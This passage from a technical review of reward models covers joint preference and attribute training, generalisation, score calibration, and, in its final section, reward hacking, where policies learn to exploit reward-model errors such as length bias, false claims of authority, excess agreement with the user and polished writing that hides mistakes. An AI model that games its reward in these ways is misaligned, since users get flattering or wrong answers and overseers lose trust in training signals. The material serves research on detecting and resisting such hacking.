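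The second theorem is that extra labels reduce the error of both heads in joint training, by the variance argument described earlier for attribute heads. It holds only in the limit of plentiful data. A lemma connects this error to preferences. The sigmoid's slope is never more than ¼, so an error of e in the gap between two scores changes the predicted preference probability by at most e/4. If each score has a typical error of 0.4 and the errors are independent, the gap has a typical error of 0.57 and the probability is off by at most about 0.14 on average.

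Joint training helped in every setting tested. Each table cell gives the score for separate training, then the score for joint training. The last two columns use the unweighted average of the attribute heads.

| Backbone | Preference pairs and ratings | Preference head, RewardBench | Attribute heads, RewardBench | Attribute heads, RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 400,000 pairs, UltraFeedback | 68.2 → 72.8 | 50.6 → 63.6 | 50.2 → 55.1 |
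| Gemma 2B | 40,000 pairs, HelpSteer2 | 64.2 → 71.0 | 55.8 → 65.4 | 51.8 → 54.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 400,000 pairs, UltraFeedback | 76.3 → 79.8 | 76.3 → 80.7 | 57.2 → 62.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 40,000 pairs, HelpSteer2 | 68.5 → 77.8 | 66.0 → 79.9 | 52.0 → 64.4 |

The joint models were trained on both datasets and each separate model on only one, so some of the gain may come from more data. In a smaller experiment, Zhang and colleagues removed this advantage by turning the HelpSteer2 ratings into preference pairs and training on both versions. The RewardBench accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter model's attribute heads still rose from 51.3% to 56.8% without new labels, although the starting accuracy was close to chance.

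Zhang and colleagues' separate attribute models look weak. *A Systematic Analysis* trained the same Mistral 7B model on the same HelpSteer2 ratings and reached 77.6%, compared with their 66.0%. With the same Gemma 2B, it reached 64.6%, compared with their 55.8%. The joint attribute heads beat these higher scores by 2.3 and 0.8 points, instead of 13.9 and 9.6. One difference is that *A Systematic Analysis* tuned the weights of the five attributes, while Zhang and colleagues averaged the attribute scores, which rewards verbosity as much as correctness.

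The way the scores are combined also explains much of the headline result, in which a 7-billion-parameter model beats Nvidia's 70-billion-parameter one by 89.0% to 88.8%, a gap far too small to rank them. The smaller model scored 79.9% with a plain average of its attribute heads, and rose to 89.0% when Zhang and colleagues added a gate like ArmoRM's, trained on the 40,000 preference pairs. Their 8-billion-parameter version, whose attribute heads were trained on 20,000 examples, reached 90.4%, level with ArmoRM, whose heads were trained on about 585,000. In the same comparison, the figures for Nemotron-4-340B-Reward are one column out of place, so its average appears as 93.7% instead of 92.0%.

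Zhang and colleagues suggest that attribute models trained alone do badly on RM-Bench because their style scores are noisy. When a right and a wrong answer share the same style, their predicted complexity and verbosity should match, but a poorly trained model predicts random differences that can outweigh the difference in quality. In their HelpSteer2 model, the complexity gap between such answers had a variance of 1.29, while the right answer led on helpfulness by an average of only 0.08. Joint training reduced the variance to 0.11 and raised the lead to 0.43. Giving the style attributes zero weight would remove this noise but would not improve the helpfulness scores.

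Published attribute and preference models have overlapping scores on RM-Bench. In the results that Zhang and colleagues collected, Nemotron averaged 69.5% and ArmoRM 67.8%, while seven single-objective models ranged from 67.4% to 70.1%.

### New prompts, new domains and new attributes

A reward model can generalise to new prompts from a familiar source, to new domains such as mathematics, or to attributes for which it has no labels, but success at one does not imply success at the others.

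Zhang and colleagues tested the first two with Gemma 2B models trained on 400,000 preference pairs from Unified-Feedback. The held-out column in the table uses new prompts from the same collection. HHH-Alignment tests helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and MT-Bench consists of multi-turn conversations. The third row is for GRM, which adds a text-generation loss to the preference loss to preserve the backbone's language skills.

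| Model | Held-out prompts | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference head only | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| Three preference models combined | 72.8 | 76.8 | 73.7 |
| Preference head with text-generation loss (GRM) | 73.8 | 79.6 | 73.4 |
| Preference head trained jointly with attributes | 76.0 | 83.2 | 73.4 |

The attribute labels raised accuracy by 3.9 points on new prompts, 9.8 on HHH-Alignment and 2.2 on MT-Bench. The gain on HHH-Alignment suggests that training on ratings of correctness and coherence helps the backbone make a new kind of judgement. However, HHH-Alignment has only about 220 comparisons, so accuracy on it has a standard error of roughly 2.5 points. On MT-Bench, the joint model did no better than GRM and slightly worse than three ordinary preference models combined. With a tenth as many pairs, the gains were 4.1, 7.1 and 3.9 points, and the joint model came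 first on all three tests.

Nvidia's results also test generalisation to new domains, because HelpSteer2 consists mainly of general conversation while RewardBench includes mathematics, code and safety. Regression on helpfulness raised the reasoning score to 95.8%, from 86.0% for the untrained model acting as a judge. Training on written justifications gave 84.9%, although it raised the trick-question score by 12 points. Wang and colleagues suggest that reasons written for general conversation are hard to extend to specialised subjects. Some of the heads' success may come from exploiting formatting artefacts in RewardBench's mathematical answers. In HelpSteer3-Preference, generative models trained with reinforcement learning beat Bradley-Terry models on mathematics and code, so the weakness of the justification-trained model seems to come from copying short human justifications rather than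 from writing text.

Only a text model can score an attribute without any labels for it, because it can read the attribute's name and description in its prompt. The RELISH study gives a rough idea of how accurate such scores are. Models with no training on its tasks produced scores that had an average correlation of 0.55 with the labels, which is enough for a rough first filter but well below the 0.66 to 0.73 that the best trained methods reached. Adding 128 worked examples to the prompt lowered the correlation slightly, to 0.523, but also reduced the error. A model trained to write one fixed string of attributes may lose some of its ability to score new ones, and none of these experiments measured how much.

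### When the more accurate judge trains a worse policy

During reinforcement learning, a reward model has to score responses that change as the policy does. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) tested whether accuracy on a fixed set of responses predicts success under these conditions, using creative writing as the task. The gold standard was a 32-billion-parameter judge trained on pairs of Reddit stories ranked by votes. It labelled the story pairs used to train smaller Qwen3 judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. One group of these smaller judges learned by imitation to write only a verdict, while the other learned to reason first, through reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts.

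The judges that reasoned were more accurate on held-out story pairs at every size. For the 4-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 60.0% to 83.2%, while imitating a larger model's reasoning gave only 64.7%. Raychev and colleagues then used the judges to train policies. At each step the policy wrote two stories, the judge chose one, and training made the chosen story more probable relative to the other.

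This order reversed in seven of eight matched settings, where the verdict-only judge produced the better policy according to the gold judge. The exception was the smallest policy. At their peaks, the policies were 126 Elo points apart on average, so the better one would win about two thirds of direct comparisons. Policies trained by reasoning judges also fell further after their peak, by 130 points on average, compared with 60 for those trained by verdict-only judges. Even among reasoning judges, a version with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than the most accurate one, a later version with 82.3%.

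Larger judges helped in both groups, including judges larger than the policy. In a fit to the 16 runs, doubling the judge's size was associated with a gain of 136 points for verdict-only judges and 116 for reasoning judges. These estimates come from a small grid with one run per cell, and the 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge did slightly better than the 14-billion-parameter one.

The two groups of judges differed in training method as well as in whether they reasoned, so the experiment cannot show that reasoning caused the reversal. The gold judge may also have favoured one side, since it was a verdict-only Qwen3 model. When Raychev and colleagues had a different, much larger Qwen3 model compare the best outputs from policies trained by each group, the policies trained by verdict-only judges won 42 of 80 comparisons, indistinguishable from an even split. High gold scores did not guarantee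 varied writing. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the policy trained by a verdict-only judge opened with the same line.

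## Calibration of the predicted scores

RewardBench only checks which of two responses gets the higher score, so doubling every score would leave a reward model's accuracy unchanged. Other uses depend on the values themselves. For example, if a developer keeps only training examples with a helpfulness score above 3, the model's scores need to match the scale annotators used. Avoiding divisive responses also requires knowing where people disagree. Calibration is the match between such numbers and human judgements. A model can be calibrated for ratings, preference probabilities or disagreement without being calibrated for the other two.

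### How to measure calibration

Predicted ratings are calibrated if the responses that the model scores at 3 have an average human rating of 3, and likewise for every other score. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). A tester groups the responses by predicted score, then averages the gaps between predictions and ratings, weighting each group b by its size n_b out of N responses:

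ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |mean prediction in b − mean rating in b|

Suppose 100 responses have predictions near 3 and an average rating of 2.6, and another 100 have predictions near 2 and an average rating of 2.1. The expected calibration error (ECE) is ½ × 0.4 + ½ × 0.1 = 0.25 points. A low ECE doesn't make a model useful, because a model that gave every response HelpSteer2's mean helpfulness rating, 2.87, would have an ECE of zero on that dataset but could not tell any two responses apart.

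Preference probabilities are calibrated if annotators choose B in about 70 of every 100 pairs for which the model gives B a 70% chance. If they choose B in only 58, the model is overconfident by 12 percentage points. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 if annotators chose B and 0 otherwise. For these pairs it is 0.58 × 0.3² + 0.42 × 0.7² = 0.258. Predicting 58% would have scored 0.244, and the difference of 0.014 is the square of the 12-point error. The rest of the score depends on how well the model separates pairs where annotators choose B from pairs where they don't.

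A tester can check predicted disagreement with the Wasserstein distance, which is how far probability has to move along the scale, on average, to turn the predicted distribution into the actual one. If half the raters give a response 0 and half give it 4, a model that puts all its probability on 2 has the right mean but a distance of 2 points. A model that splits its probability equally between 1 and 3 has the same mean and a distance of 1. The simplest check for a model that predicts quantiles is coverage. For example, about 90% of ratings should fall at or below the predicted 0.9 quantile.

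### Preference scores

The Bradley-Terry model turns the gap between two scores into a probability, and the regular loss is lowest when these probabilities match the frequencies in the labels. The losses that use preference strength lack this property. In the earlier example, annotators preferred the long answer in only 40 of 100 similar pairs, but the scaled loss gives it a 67% chance of being preferred. The margin loss exaggerates majorities: if annotators slightly prefer one kind of answer in 70% of pairs, the margin loss is lowest at a gap of 1.43, which corresponds to a probability of 81%.

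The labels in HelpSteer2-Preference also limit what a predicted probability can mean. Wang and colleagues kept three annotators' choices for each pair, then removed pairs where those choices were more than two points apart or their average rounded to zero. The scale has no zero, so choices within two points of each other can favour different responses only if each is −1 or 1, and the average of such choices rounds to zero. In every remaining pair, therefore, the three annotators all preferred the same response. If a model trained on these pairs predicts 70%, that can express doubt about which response the annotators favoured, but it is not an estimate that 30% of people would choose the other one. The study does not compare the predicted probabilities with how often people chose each response.

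The absolute value of a Bradley-Terry score has no fixed meaning, because adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt leaves the loss unchanged. On RewardBench responses, the best HelpSteer2-Preference model gave rewards from −33.50 to 2.654. It was initialized from a helpfulness regression model trained on ratings from 0 to 4, but the preference loss did not keep its scores on that scale. A response with a reward of −15 was equally likely to be the better or the worse one in its pair.

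A single quality threshold does not work across prompts. Suppose two responses to one prompt score −2 and −6, and two responses to another score −14 and −18. Both gaps are 4, so the model gives the better response to each prompt a 98% chance of being preferred. A threshold of −10 keeps both responses to the first prompt and discards both responses to the second. No threshold can keep only the better response to each prompt, because the worse response to the first prompt scores higher than the better response to the second.

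A developer can remove the prompt's constant by subtracting the score of a reference response to the same prompt. The difference determines the predicted chance of beating the reference, so a threshold of zero means a 50% chance on every prompt. But if the references varied in quality, the same threshold would still require better responses on some prompts than on others.

### Attribute scores

HelpSteer2-Preference calls the scores from regression models "well-calibrated" because they typically stay within the range of the training ratings, 0 to 4, where each value has a meaning, such as 3 for mostly helpful. Staying in range is a much weaker property than matching the ratings, since a model that assigned random scores between 0 and 4 would also have it.

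The squared-error loss gives a better reason to expect calibration. When a head with an offset b reaches the minimum of the loss, the gradients for its weights and its offset are both zero:

Σ (ŝ − s) h = 0 and Σ (ŝ − s) = 0

Since the prediction ŝ is a linear function of h, Σ (ŝ − s) ŝ = 0, where the sum runs over the training responses. The errors then average zero and are uncorrelated with the predicted score. A line fitted to the ratings against the predictions would have a slope of 1 and pass through the origin. Predictions that move towards the average can still be calibrated, because the average is correct for a group of responses that the model cannot tell apart.

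This argument applies only to the training data and a fully fitted head. Wang and colleagues removed non-English prompts and prompts containing snippets of popular programming languages from HelpSteer2, because their annotators were not expected to judge them. A predicted helpfulness score of 3 for a Python function is therefore based on almost no comparable human ratings.

The claim would be easy to test on familiar prompts, since the HelpSteer2 validation set has about 1,000 rated responses. If the predictions explain half the variance in helpfulness, sorting the responses by predicted score into ten groups of 100 would give each group's mean rating a standard error of about 0.09 points. That is small enough to detect a quarter-point gap between the mean prediction and the mean rating. HelpSteer2-Preference reports no such test.

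The study recommends regression models for filtering training data because they support both an absolute threshold and a relative rule, such as keeping the best of ten responses. Even when predictions are calibrated, fewer predictions than ratings will exceed a high absolute threshold, because predictions vary less. In the earlier example, the standard deviations were 0.90 for predictions and 1.27 for ratings. If both were normally distributed, about 24% of predictions would exceed 3.5, compared with 31% of ratings.

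### Adding a spread to the predicted rating

A regression head predicts only the mean rating. Dorka replaced it with heads that predict quantiles, the values below which a given fraction τ of the ratings fall. For a rating s and a predicted quantile q, the loss is

L = τ (s − q) if s ≥ q
L = (1 − τ)(q − s) if s < q

With τ = 0.9, the loss for a prediction that is too low is nine times the loss for one that is too high by the same amount, so the best prediction has 10% of the ratings above it. If half the raters give a response 0 and half give it 4, the average loss for τ = 0.1 is 0.2 at q = 0, 1.0 at q = 2 and 1.8 at q = 4. The model therefore learns to predict 0 for the 0.1 quantile and, by the same arithmetic, 4 for the 0.9 quantile. Together, these predictions show that the ratings are far apart, which can't be seen from their mean of 2.

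Dorka fitted 19 quantiles, from 0.05 to 0.95, for each of ArmoRM's 19 attributes, using 361 linear regressions on the frozen hidden states of an 8-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry model and at most 60,000 examples per attribute. The resulting model scored 91.2% on RewardBench, against 90.8% for ArmoRM, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Dorka also trained one policy on the mean of the predicted distribution and another on a risk-averse reward that penalises low values more heavily. The risk-averse policy had higher predicted values for the five lowest quantiles and a similar mean, but these values came from the same reward model used to train the policies.

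Dorka does not report coverage, such as whether 5% of held-out ratings fall below the predicted 0.05 quantile. Good coverage would still not prove that the predicted spread reflects disagreement between people. The original HelpSteer has one annotator per response, so the model can only learn the spread from different responses that the backbone represents similarly. This spread mixes differences between raters with differences in quality that the backbone does not capture. GPT-4 gave all the ratings in UltraFeedback, the largest source, so the spread there contains no human disagreement. Dorka suggests training on the raw, conflicting annotations of each response as future work.

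SteerLM 2.0, the policy-training method in the HelpSteer2 paper, adds a spread without a new head. It rescales the predicted score to a number r between 0 and 1 and uses it to set the two parameters of a Beta distribution, a family of curves on that interval:

α = 24r and β = 24 − α

A score of 3 out of 4 gives r = 0.75, α = 18 and β = 6. The beta distribution with these parameters has a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of √(0.75 × 0.25 / 25) = 0.087, or 0.35 points on the original scale. The probability of each rating is the area under its part of the curve. With boundaries halfway between the ratings, a 3 gets 85.5%, a 2 gets 8.6% and a 4 gets 5.9%.

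Wang and colleagues chose 24 because it matches the distribution of the training data. The curve's width does not depend on how much the annotators disagreed, and the curve seems too narrow to represent individual opinions. The published kappa for helpfulness implies that individual ratings of the same response have a standard deviation of roughly 0.6 points. The average of three such ratings would have a standard deviation of about 0.34, close to the curve's 0.35. The curve therefore appears to describe uncertainty about the averaged label, not the range of opinions a user might encounter.

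### Probabilities over score tokens

A model that writes its scores as text gives every possible rating a probability. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested how useful those probabilities are. They prompted GPT-4o and three judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters to score single responses from 1 to 9, score two responses together, or name the better of two. Each judge did this with and without first writing a short explanation. The mean of the distribution gave higher accuracy than the mode, the most probable score, in 92 of 120 cases.

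The table shows RewardBench results for single responses scored without an explanation. The squared error is a Brier score for the judge's degree of preference between the two responses, and always answering 50% would give 0.25.

| Judge | Accuracy, mode | Accuracy, mean | Ties with the mode | Squared error, mode | Squared error, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.0% | 88.0% | 17% | 0.118 | 0.102 |
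| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.2% | 79.3% | 35% | 0.192 | 0.155 |

Most of the accuracy gained by using means instead of modes comes from pairs where the modes tie, which count as half correct. GPT-4o's modes tied in 17% of pairs, and the means picked the right response in 72% of those. This adds 0.17 × (0.72 − 0.5), or 3.7 points, out of a total gain of 4.0. For Llama, the same calculation gives 6.7 of 7.1 points. Even on a finer, 99-level scale, GPT-4o's modes tied in 20% of pairs.

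Several people had judged some of the MT-Bench pairs, so Wang and colleagues compared each LLM judge's degree of preference with the average human choice. Using the mean reduced the squared error from 0.145 to 0.097 for GPT-4o and from 0.142 to 0.104 for Llama. This comes close to testing whether a 70% preference means that 70% of people agree, although squared error also falls when a judge is better at telling easy pairs apart.

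Writing an explanation first made the score distributions narrower. For single responses on RewardBench, GPT-4o's average standard deviation was 0.82 points on the nine-point scale without an explanation and 0.31 with one. For Llama it was 0.81 and 0.48. The narrower distributions were often less useful. When judges gave scores and the study used the mean, accuracy was higher without an explanation in 30 of 40 cases. Llama's accuracy rose from 72.7% to 79.3% without an explanation. Judges that only named the better response were usually more accurate when they reasoned first, except GPT-4o on RewardBench.

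The study's interpretation is that the judge commits itself to one line of reasoning. The total variance of the score has two parts:

total variance = average variance after a critique + variance between critiques

Suppose half of a judge's possible critiques lead to a score of 2 with probability 1, and the other half to a score of 4 with probability 1. The standard deviation of the score is 0 after any single critique but 1 across critiques. The judges in this study wrote only their most probable critique, so their predicted distributions left out the variation across critiques. To estimate a generative reward model's uncertainty, a developer therefore has to sample several critiques and combine the resulting distributions.

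### Pooling several judges

Another way to improve the distribution is to combine judges. Liu, James and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeMoE*, pooled the score distributions of six models with 7 to 12 billion parameters before computing a mean. A small network, trained on human scores, gives each judge j a weight α_j for the response in question. The pooled probability of score k is then

q_k ∝ exp( (1/T) Σ_j α_j log p_k^(j) )

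where p_k^(j) is judge j's probability for that score and T is 0.7. Across the main set of test conditions, JudgeMoE had an average ECE of 0.059 on a scale from 0 to 1. Single judges and pools with fixed weights had values between 0.179 and 0.221. On a five-point scale, that is a drop from at least 0.7 points to about 0.24. Some of the gain may come from the human labels rather than from pooling, since a single judge with a correction fitted to the same labels would improve too.

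The low ECE applies only to the final mean score. Liu and colleagues state that it does not show the token probabilities are calibrated, and they leave annotator disagreement out of the study. JudgeMoE's formula would also distort such disagreement. If one judge gives scores of 2, 3 and 4 probabilities of 0.89, 0.10 and 0.01, and another gives the reverse, a plain average puts 45% on each extreme and 10% on 3. With equal weights, JudgeMoE's formula puts about a third on each score, because multiplying probabilities raises the share of a compromise score that neither judge rules out.

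### Calibration depends on the rater

A score of 3 can match one group of raters and not another. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to answer a prompt and then predict how GPT-5.4 would score the answer on the five HelpSteer2 attributes, from 0 to 9. They used 160 examples, alternating reinforcement learning with training on GPT-5.4's actual scores. Their measure of calibration was

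(1 − mean absolute error / 9)²

The measure rose from 0.632 to 0.731 on HelpSteer2 validation prompts, which corresponds to a drop in the typical error from about 1.8 points to 1.3. Before training, the model predicted middle scores better than extreme ones. Its errors became more even across the range after training, probably in part because Zhang and colleagues sampled high, middle and low scores in similar numbers. Sampling at random instead lowered the measure by 0.009 to 0.024.

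This measure is closer to accuracy than to calibration. If half the true scores are 6 and half are 8, a model that always predicts 7 gets 0.79, and it is calibrated but useless for telling responses apart. A miscalibrated model that scores every response one point too low also gets 0.79, although it ranks them all correctly and adding a point to each score would fix it.

The target scores also came from another AI system, GPT-5.4, not from people. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the responses, the trained model's result on the same prompts was 0.670, and with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite it was 0.709. Both results were higher than before training, so the model had learned something the judges share, but its scores matched GPT-5.4's best.

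### Correcting scores after training

A developer who has some human ratings can correct a judge's scores without changing its weights. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Quantiles, Not Points*, tested quantile matching, which replaces each score with the human score at the same rank:

g(j) = F_H⁻¹( F_J(j) )

F_J(j) is the share of the judge's scores at or below j, and F_H is the same function for human scores. Suppose a lenient judge gives 10% of responses a 2, 20% a 3, 30% a 4 and 40% a 5. Humans give 10% a 1, 20% a 2, 30% a 3, 30% a 4 and 10% a 5. The judge's 4s end at the 60th percentile, as do the human 3s, so the map turns a 4 into a 3. A 5 stays a 5, because the map can't separate out the responses that humans would have rated 4. A second version maps every possible score in the judge's token distribution and keeps each score's probability, which allows finer distinctions.

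Subasic and colleagues compared quantile matching with more than a dozen other corrections, using GPT-5, Kimi K3 and two smaller judges on five datasets that included HelpSteer2. They fitted each attribute separately and tested on a held-out 30% of the data. Quantile matching had a median absolute error of 0.53 points, 31% lower than the raw scores and close to the best method's 0.52. Its median Wasserstein distance was 0.26, or 0.24 for the version that uses the whole distribution, compared with 0.29 or more for every other method. The median rank correlation with human scores was 0.494 both before and after correction, so the corrections changed the scale without making the judges better at ordering responses.

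These distances compare the distribution of scores across all responses, so they don't measure the spread of opinion about each one. A judge that gives 2s and 4s in the right proportions but to the wrong responses has a distance of zero. Matching the overall distribution can also conflict with calibrating individual scores. If judge and human scores are linearly related with a correlation of 0.5, responses that the judge scores two standard deviations above its mean have human scores that average only one standard deviation above the human mean. Regression predicts one for these responses, while quantile matching outputs two. Quantile matching suits a developer who wants the right share of responses to pass a threshold, and regression suits one who wants the best estimate for each response.

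The methods that learn from one example or batch at a time needed few ratings. Their error was typically 5–6% above the lowest point of the run after 200 ratings, and about 9% above it after 100. More ratings did not help on every dataset. On BiGGen Bench, where each task has its own scoring criteria, no method reached the error level typical of the other datasets.

The corrections available for a reward model depend on its target.

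| Target | No labels needed | Held-out labels needed | Several separate judgements per item needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | subtract a reference response's score | rescale the gaps | match probabilities to the share of people who prefer each response |
| Vector | none for the rating scale | fit a straight line or quantile map for each attribute; add an error margin | match the spread to disagreement |
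| Text-encoded | use the mean; average over critiques | the same maps and margins as for a vector | match token probabilities to disagreement |

A developer can rescale a preference model's score gaps by dividing them by a constant T, called a temperature, chosen to best fit held-out choices. In the example where a predicted 70% was right 58% of the time, T would be about 2.6. The developer could estimate T without new annotation from the 352 validation pairs in HelpSteer2-Preference, but those pairs passed the same filter as the training pairs. Matching the share of people who prefer each response would require pairs on which annotators were free to disagree.

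A developer can calculate an error margin from the sizes of past errors. If 90% of held-out predictions are within 1.4 points of the rating, the developer can report a predicted 3 as 3 ± 1.4. This range should contain the rating in about 90% of similar cases overall, but the margin is the same for a response that everyone likes as for one that divides people. For new subjects, the developer needs new ratings whichever kind of target is used, because old labels can't show whether the scale has shifted.

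Rescaling attributes separately can change how responses rank by their weighted sum, even though rescaling a single score leaves its ranking unchanged. If calibration stretches the correctness scores by a factor of 1.5, a weight of 0.8 on correctness has the same effect as a weight of 1.2 did before. A developer who tuned the weights on uncalibrated scores would have to tune them again.

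## Reward hacking under each kind of target

A reward model can match human ratings on average and still overrate a few responses. These errors have little effect on results on a fixed test set because they are rare. Optimising against the reward model makes them common, because it selects responses with high scores, and a response can score highly because it is good or because it is overrated.

Suppose a reward model scores 99% of a policy's responses correctly but gives five points too many to the other 1%, which are poor responses that share a feature it overrates. If five extra points always rank these responses first, best-of-n selection returns one of them whenever the n samples include one. The probability of this is 1 − 0.99^n, which is 4% for n = 4, 15% for n = 16 and 98% for n = 405. In reinforcement learning, whenever the policy generates an overrated response, the algorithm makes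 similar ones more probable, so later batches contain more of them.

### Proxy and gold scores

Researchers detect reward hacking by scoring the same responses twice. The proxy score comes from the reward model that guides the optimisation, and the gold score comes from a judge that they trust more and keep out of the optimisation. If both scores rise, the responses are improving by the gold judge's standard. If the proxy score rises while the gold score falls, the policy is hacking the reward.

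The proxy score can rise faster than the gold score without reward hacking. Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed, and the error has half the standard deviation of true quality. Then, on average, 80% of any gain in the proxy score reflects better quality, and more selection keeps improving the responses. The gold score starts to fall when overrated responses displace good ones at the top of the ranking, as in the 1% example.

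Researchers usually plot both scores against the KL divergence between the optimised responses and those of the original policy. For best-of-n selection, it is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula follows from ranking all possible responses by proxy score, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. A single response is equally likely to fall at any rank u, while the best of n has a density of n × u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density over the selected responses. If no scores tie, the average of log u is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n−1)/n. This is 0 for n = 1, 0.64 for n = 4, 1.84 for n = 16 and about 5 for n = 405. Reaching 10 would take roughly 60,000 responses per prompt, so normally only reinforcement learning goes that far.

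A policy can move far from its starting point without hacking the reward model. Raychev and colleagues varied the coefficient that keeps a story-writing policy near its starting point. The policy's gold rating peaked at about 378 Elo points at the strongest setting and reached 1,122 at a setting 50 times weaker. The verdict-only judge in that experiment evidently remained useful for judging stories some distance from the original ones.

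The gold judge is usually another reward model, because human ratings of every candidate would cost too much. If the judge shares an error with the proxy, such as a preference for long answers, exploiting that error raises both scores, so it looks like progress.

### Exploits of a single preference score

The best-known weakness of scalar reward models is that they reward length. ODIN, a method from 2024, uses separate heads for quality and length. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) reports that ODIN then optimises the policy on the quality head alone. This goes further than adding a verbosity output to a vector target, because the length score is not used in policy training. It still depends on the quality head not learning to reward length, and it does not address other biases.

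Zhang and colleagues, who developed the joint preference and attribute model SMORM, tested ODIN on prompts unlike those in its training data. The gold score rose modestly in best-of-n selection but fell during reinforcement learning. They conclude that correcting only for length does not prevent reward hacking.

Tests on pairs of equal length point the same way. Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, built a benchmark of 1,203 pairs, each with a sound response and one that contains a flaw likely to attract a high score. The flaws follow 13 patterns in five groups:

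- unsupported claims of authority
- missing or reversed steps in the reasoning
- too much agreement with the user, or the removal of necessary caveats
- an answer to a related but different question
- polished writing that hides errors

For 784 pairs on law, policy and compliance, two lawyers prepared the questions and sound responses, GPT-5-mini rewrote each response to add one flaw, and three law students reviewed the results. The flawed versions are on average only 1% longer, so a preference for longer responses explains little here. The remaining 419 pairs come from RewardBench's trick questions.

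The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each of eight scalar reward models scored the sound response higher. Guessing would give 50%. The last column is for an editing method tested on the same models.

| Reward model | Average | Weakest pattern | Targeted patterns, before → after editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3 (0.6B) | 67.5 | 33.9 (authority) | 53.2 → 85.5 |
| InternLM2 (1.8B) | 70.0 | 45.7 (off-topic) | 58.9 → 78.9 |
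| GRM-Llama-3.2 (3B) | 74.2 | 21.4 (missing caveats) | 46.5 → 82.9 |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.2 (3B) | 82.8 | 65.7 (authority) | 75.1 → 92.4 |
| RM-Mistral (7B) | 71.0 | 43.5 (polished writing) | 67.9 → 90.3 |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 (8B) | 71.8 | 40.0 (missing caveats) | 57.5 → 87.0 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1 (8B) | 84.1 | 60.9 (authority) | 65.9 → 84.4 |
| InternLM2 (20B) | 79.9 | 61.4 (reasoning) | 73.2 → 88.4 |

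Five of the eight models did worse than guessing on at least one pattern, and the patterns differed from model to model. The largest model did worse than two smaller ones.

HARVE, the editing method, changes the head of a scalar model without retraining it. It targets the three or four patterns on which a model does worst among the law, policy and compliance pairs, and keeps the trick questions for testing only. For each targeted pattern, Liu and colleagues take the training pairs in which the model prefers the flawed response. They average the differences between the two hidden states, which gives one direction in h for each pattern. They then reduce the head's weight vector w along those directions:

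w_new = w − α P w

P projects w onto the span of the hacking directions. Suppose h has only two features, substance and false authority, and w = (1, 0.5). If the hacking direction is (0, 1), α = 1 gives (1, 0), so false authority no longer affects the reward. α = 1.5 gives (1, −0.25), so false authority lowers the reward. The chosen values of α ranged from 1.1 to 2.5, so all eight edited models penalise movement in directions that they used to reward.

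Average accuracy on the targeted patterns rose from 62.3% to 86.2%, compared with 69.6% for the better of two fine-tuned versions of each model. (The paper's text gives the gain as 21.1 points, which is less than its individual results imply.) On the remaining patterns, five models improved and three lost up to 1.9 points. Average accuracy on the hard part of RM-Bench rose from 56.4% to 61.7%, but nearly half of the total gain came from RM-Mistral. Liu and colleagues also chose α partly using RM-Bench.

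They also estimated a style direction by contrasting long and short responses. Removing only that direction lowered accuracy on the targeted patterns by 0.8 points on average. Removing only the rest of each hacking direction raised accuracy by 5.3 points, and removing the whole hacking direction raised it by 16.7 points. A separate head for length or style would probably not fix most of these errors.

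HARVE may work less well against a policy than on a fixed set of pairs, because a policy could exploit a flaw outside the 13 patterns. Liu and colleagues did not train policies on the edited scores.

### Fooling several scores at once

The argument for a vector target is that a policy has to raise several scores together, so a trick that inflates one attribute may gain little overall. How much protection this gives depends on whether the errors coincide. If each of K attribute scores has an error with standard deviation s, and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the error in their average has a standard deviation of

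s × √( (1 + (K − 1)ρ) / K )

If a reward averages five attribute scores whose errors each have standard deviation s, the error in the average has standard deviation 0.45s when the errors are independent but 0.92s when each pair has a correlation of 0.8. At that correlation, averaging five scores protects against reward hacking little better than using one.

The five outputs are likely to be strongly correlated when they all depend on the same hidden state h. If a confident tone moves h in a direction that raises every score, a policy can raise all five just by learning that tone. If the scores are combined with fixed weights, the combined reward also has the same form as a scalar model's output.

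An attribute that is easy to inflate is a problem when the overall score is a plain average, because the average rises when any one attribute does. Zhang and colleagues use this average, though they argue that a policy cannot maximise it by improving helpfulness while neglecting verbosity. Making a response two points wordier and two points more complex raises the average of the five HelpSteer2 scores by 0.8, enough to offset a fall in correctness from 4 to 0.

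SMORM's policy experiments test the argument directly. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on Skywork's 80,000 preference pairs and on HelpSteer2 ratings, then used them on prompts from a different dataset, Unified-Feedback. Both the reward models and the policy started from Gemma 2B. Reinforcement learning used 20,000 prompts and PPO, which raises the reward while penalising distance from the starting policy. Best-of-n selection used 1,000 other prompts, with n up to 405. The study plots the gold scores as curves, and the table describes their directions.

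| Reward model | Gold score in reinforcement learning | Gold score in best-of-n selection |
|---|---|---|
| ODIN | fell | rose modestly |
| GRM (preference loss plus text-generation loss) | rose | fell as n grew |
| Separate preference and attribute models, averaged | rose steadily, above ODIN and GRM | rose, but less than with the preference model alone |
| SMORM, preference head only | rose well above all of these | rose well above all of these |
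| SMORM, average of both kinds of head | about the same as the preference head | about the same as the preference head |

Averaging in a separate attribute model did better than two other defences, but in best-of-n selection it did worse than leaving that model out. Zhang and colleagues blame the weak attribute model, whose errors made the combined ranking worse. Adding scores protects against hacking only if the added scores are accurate enough.

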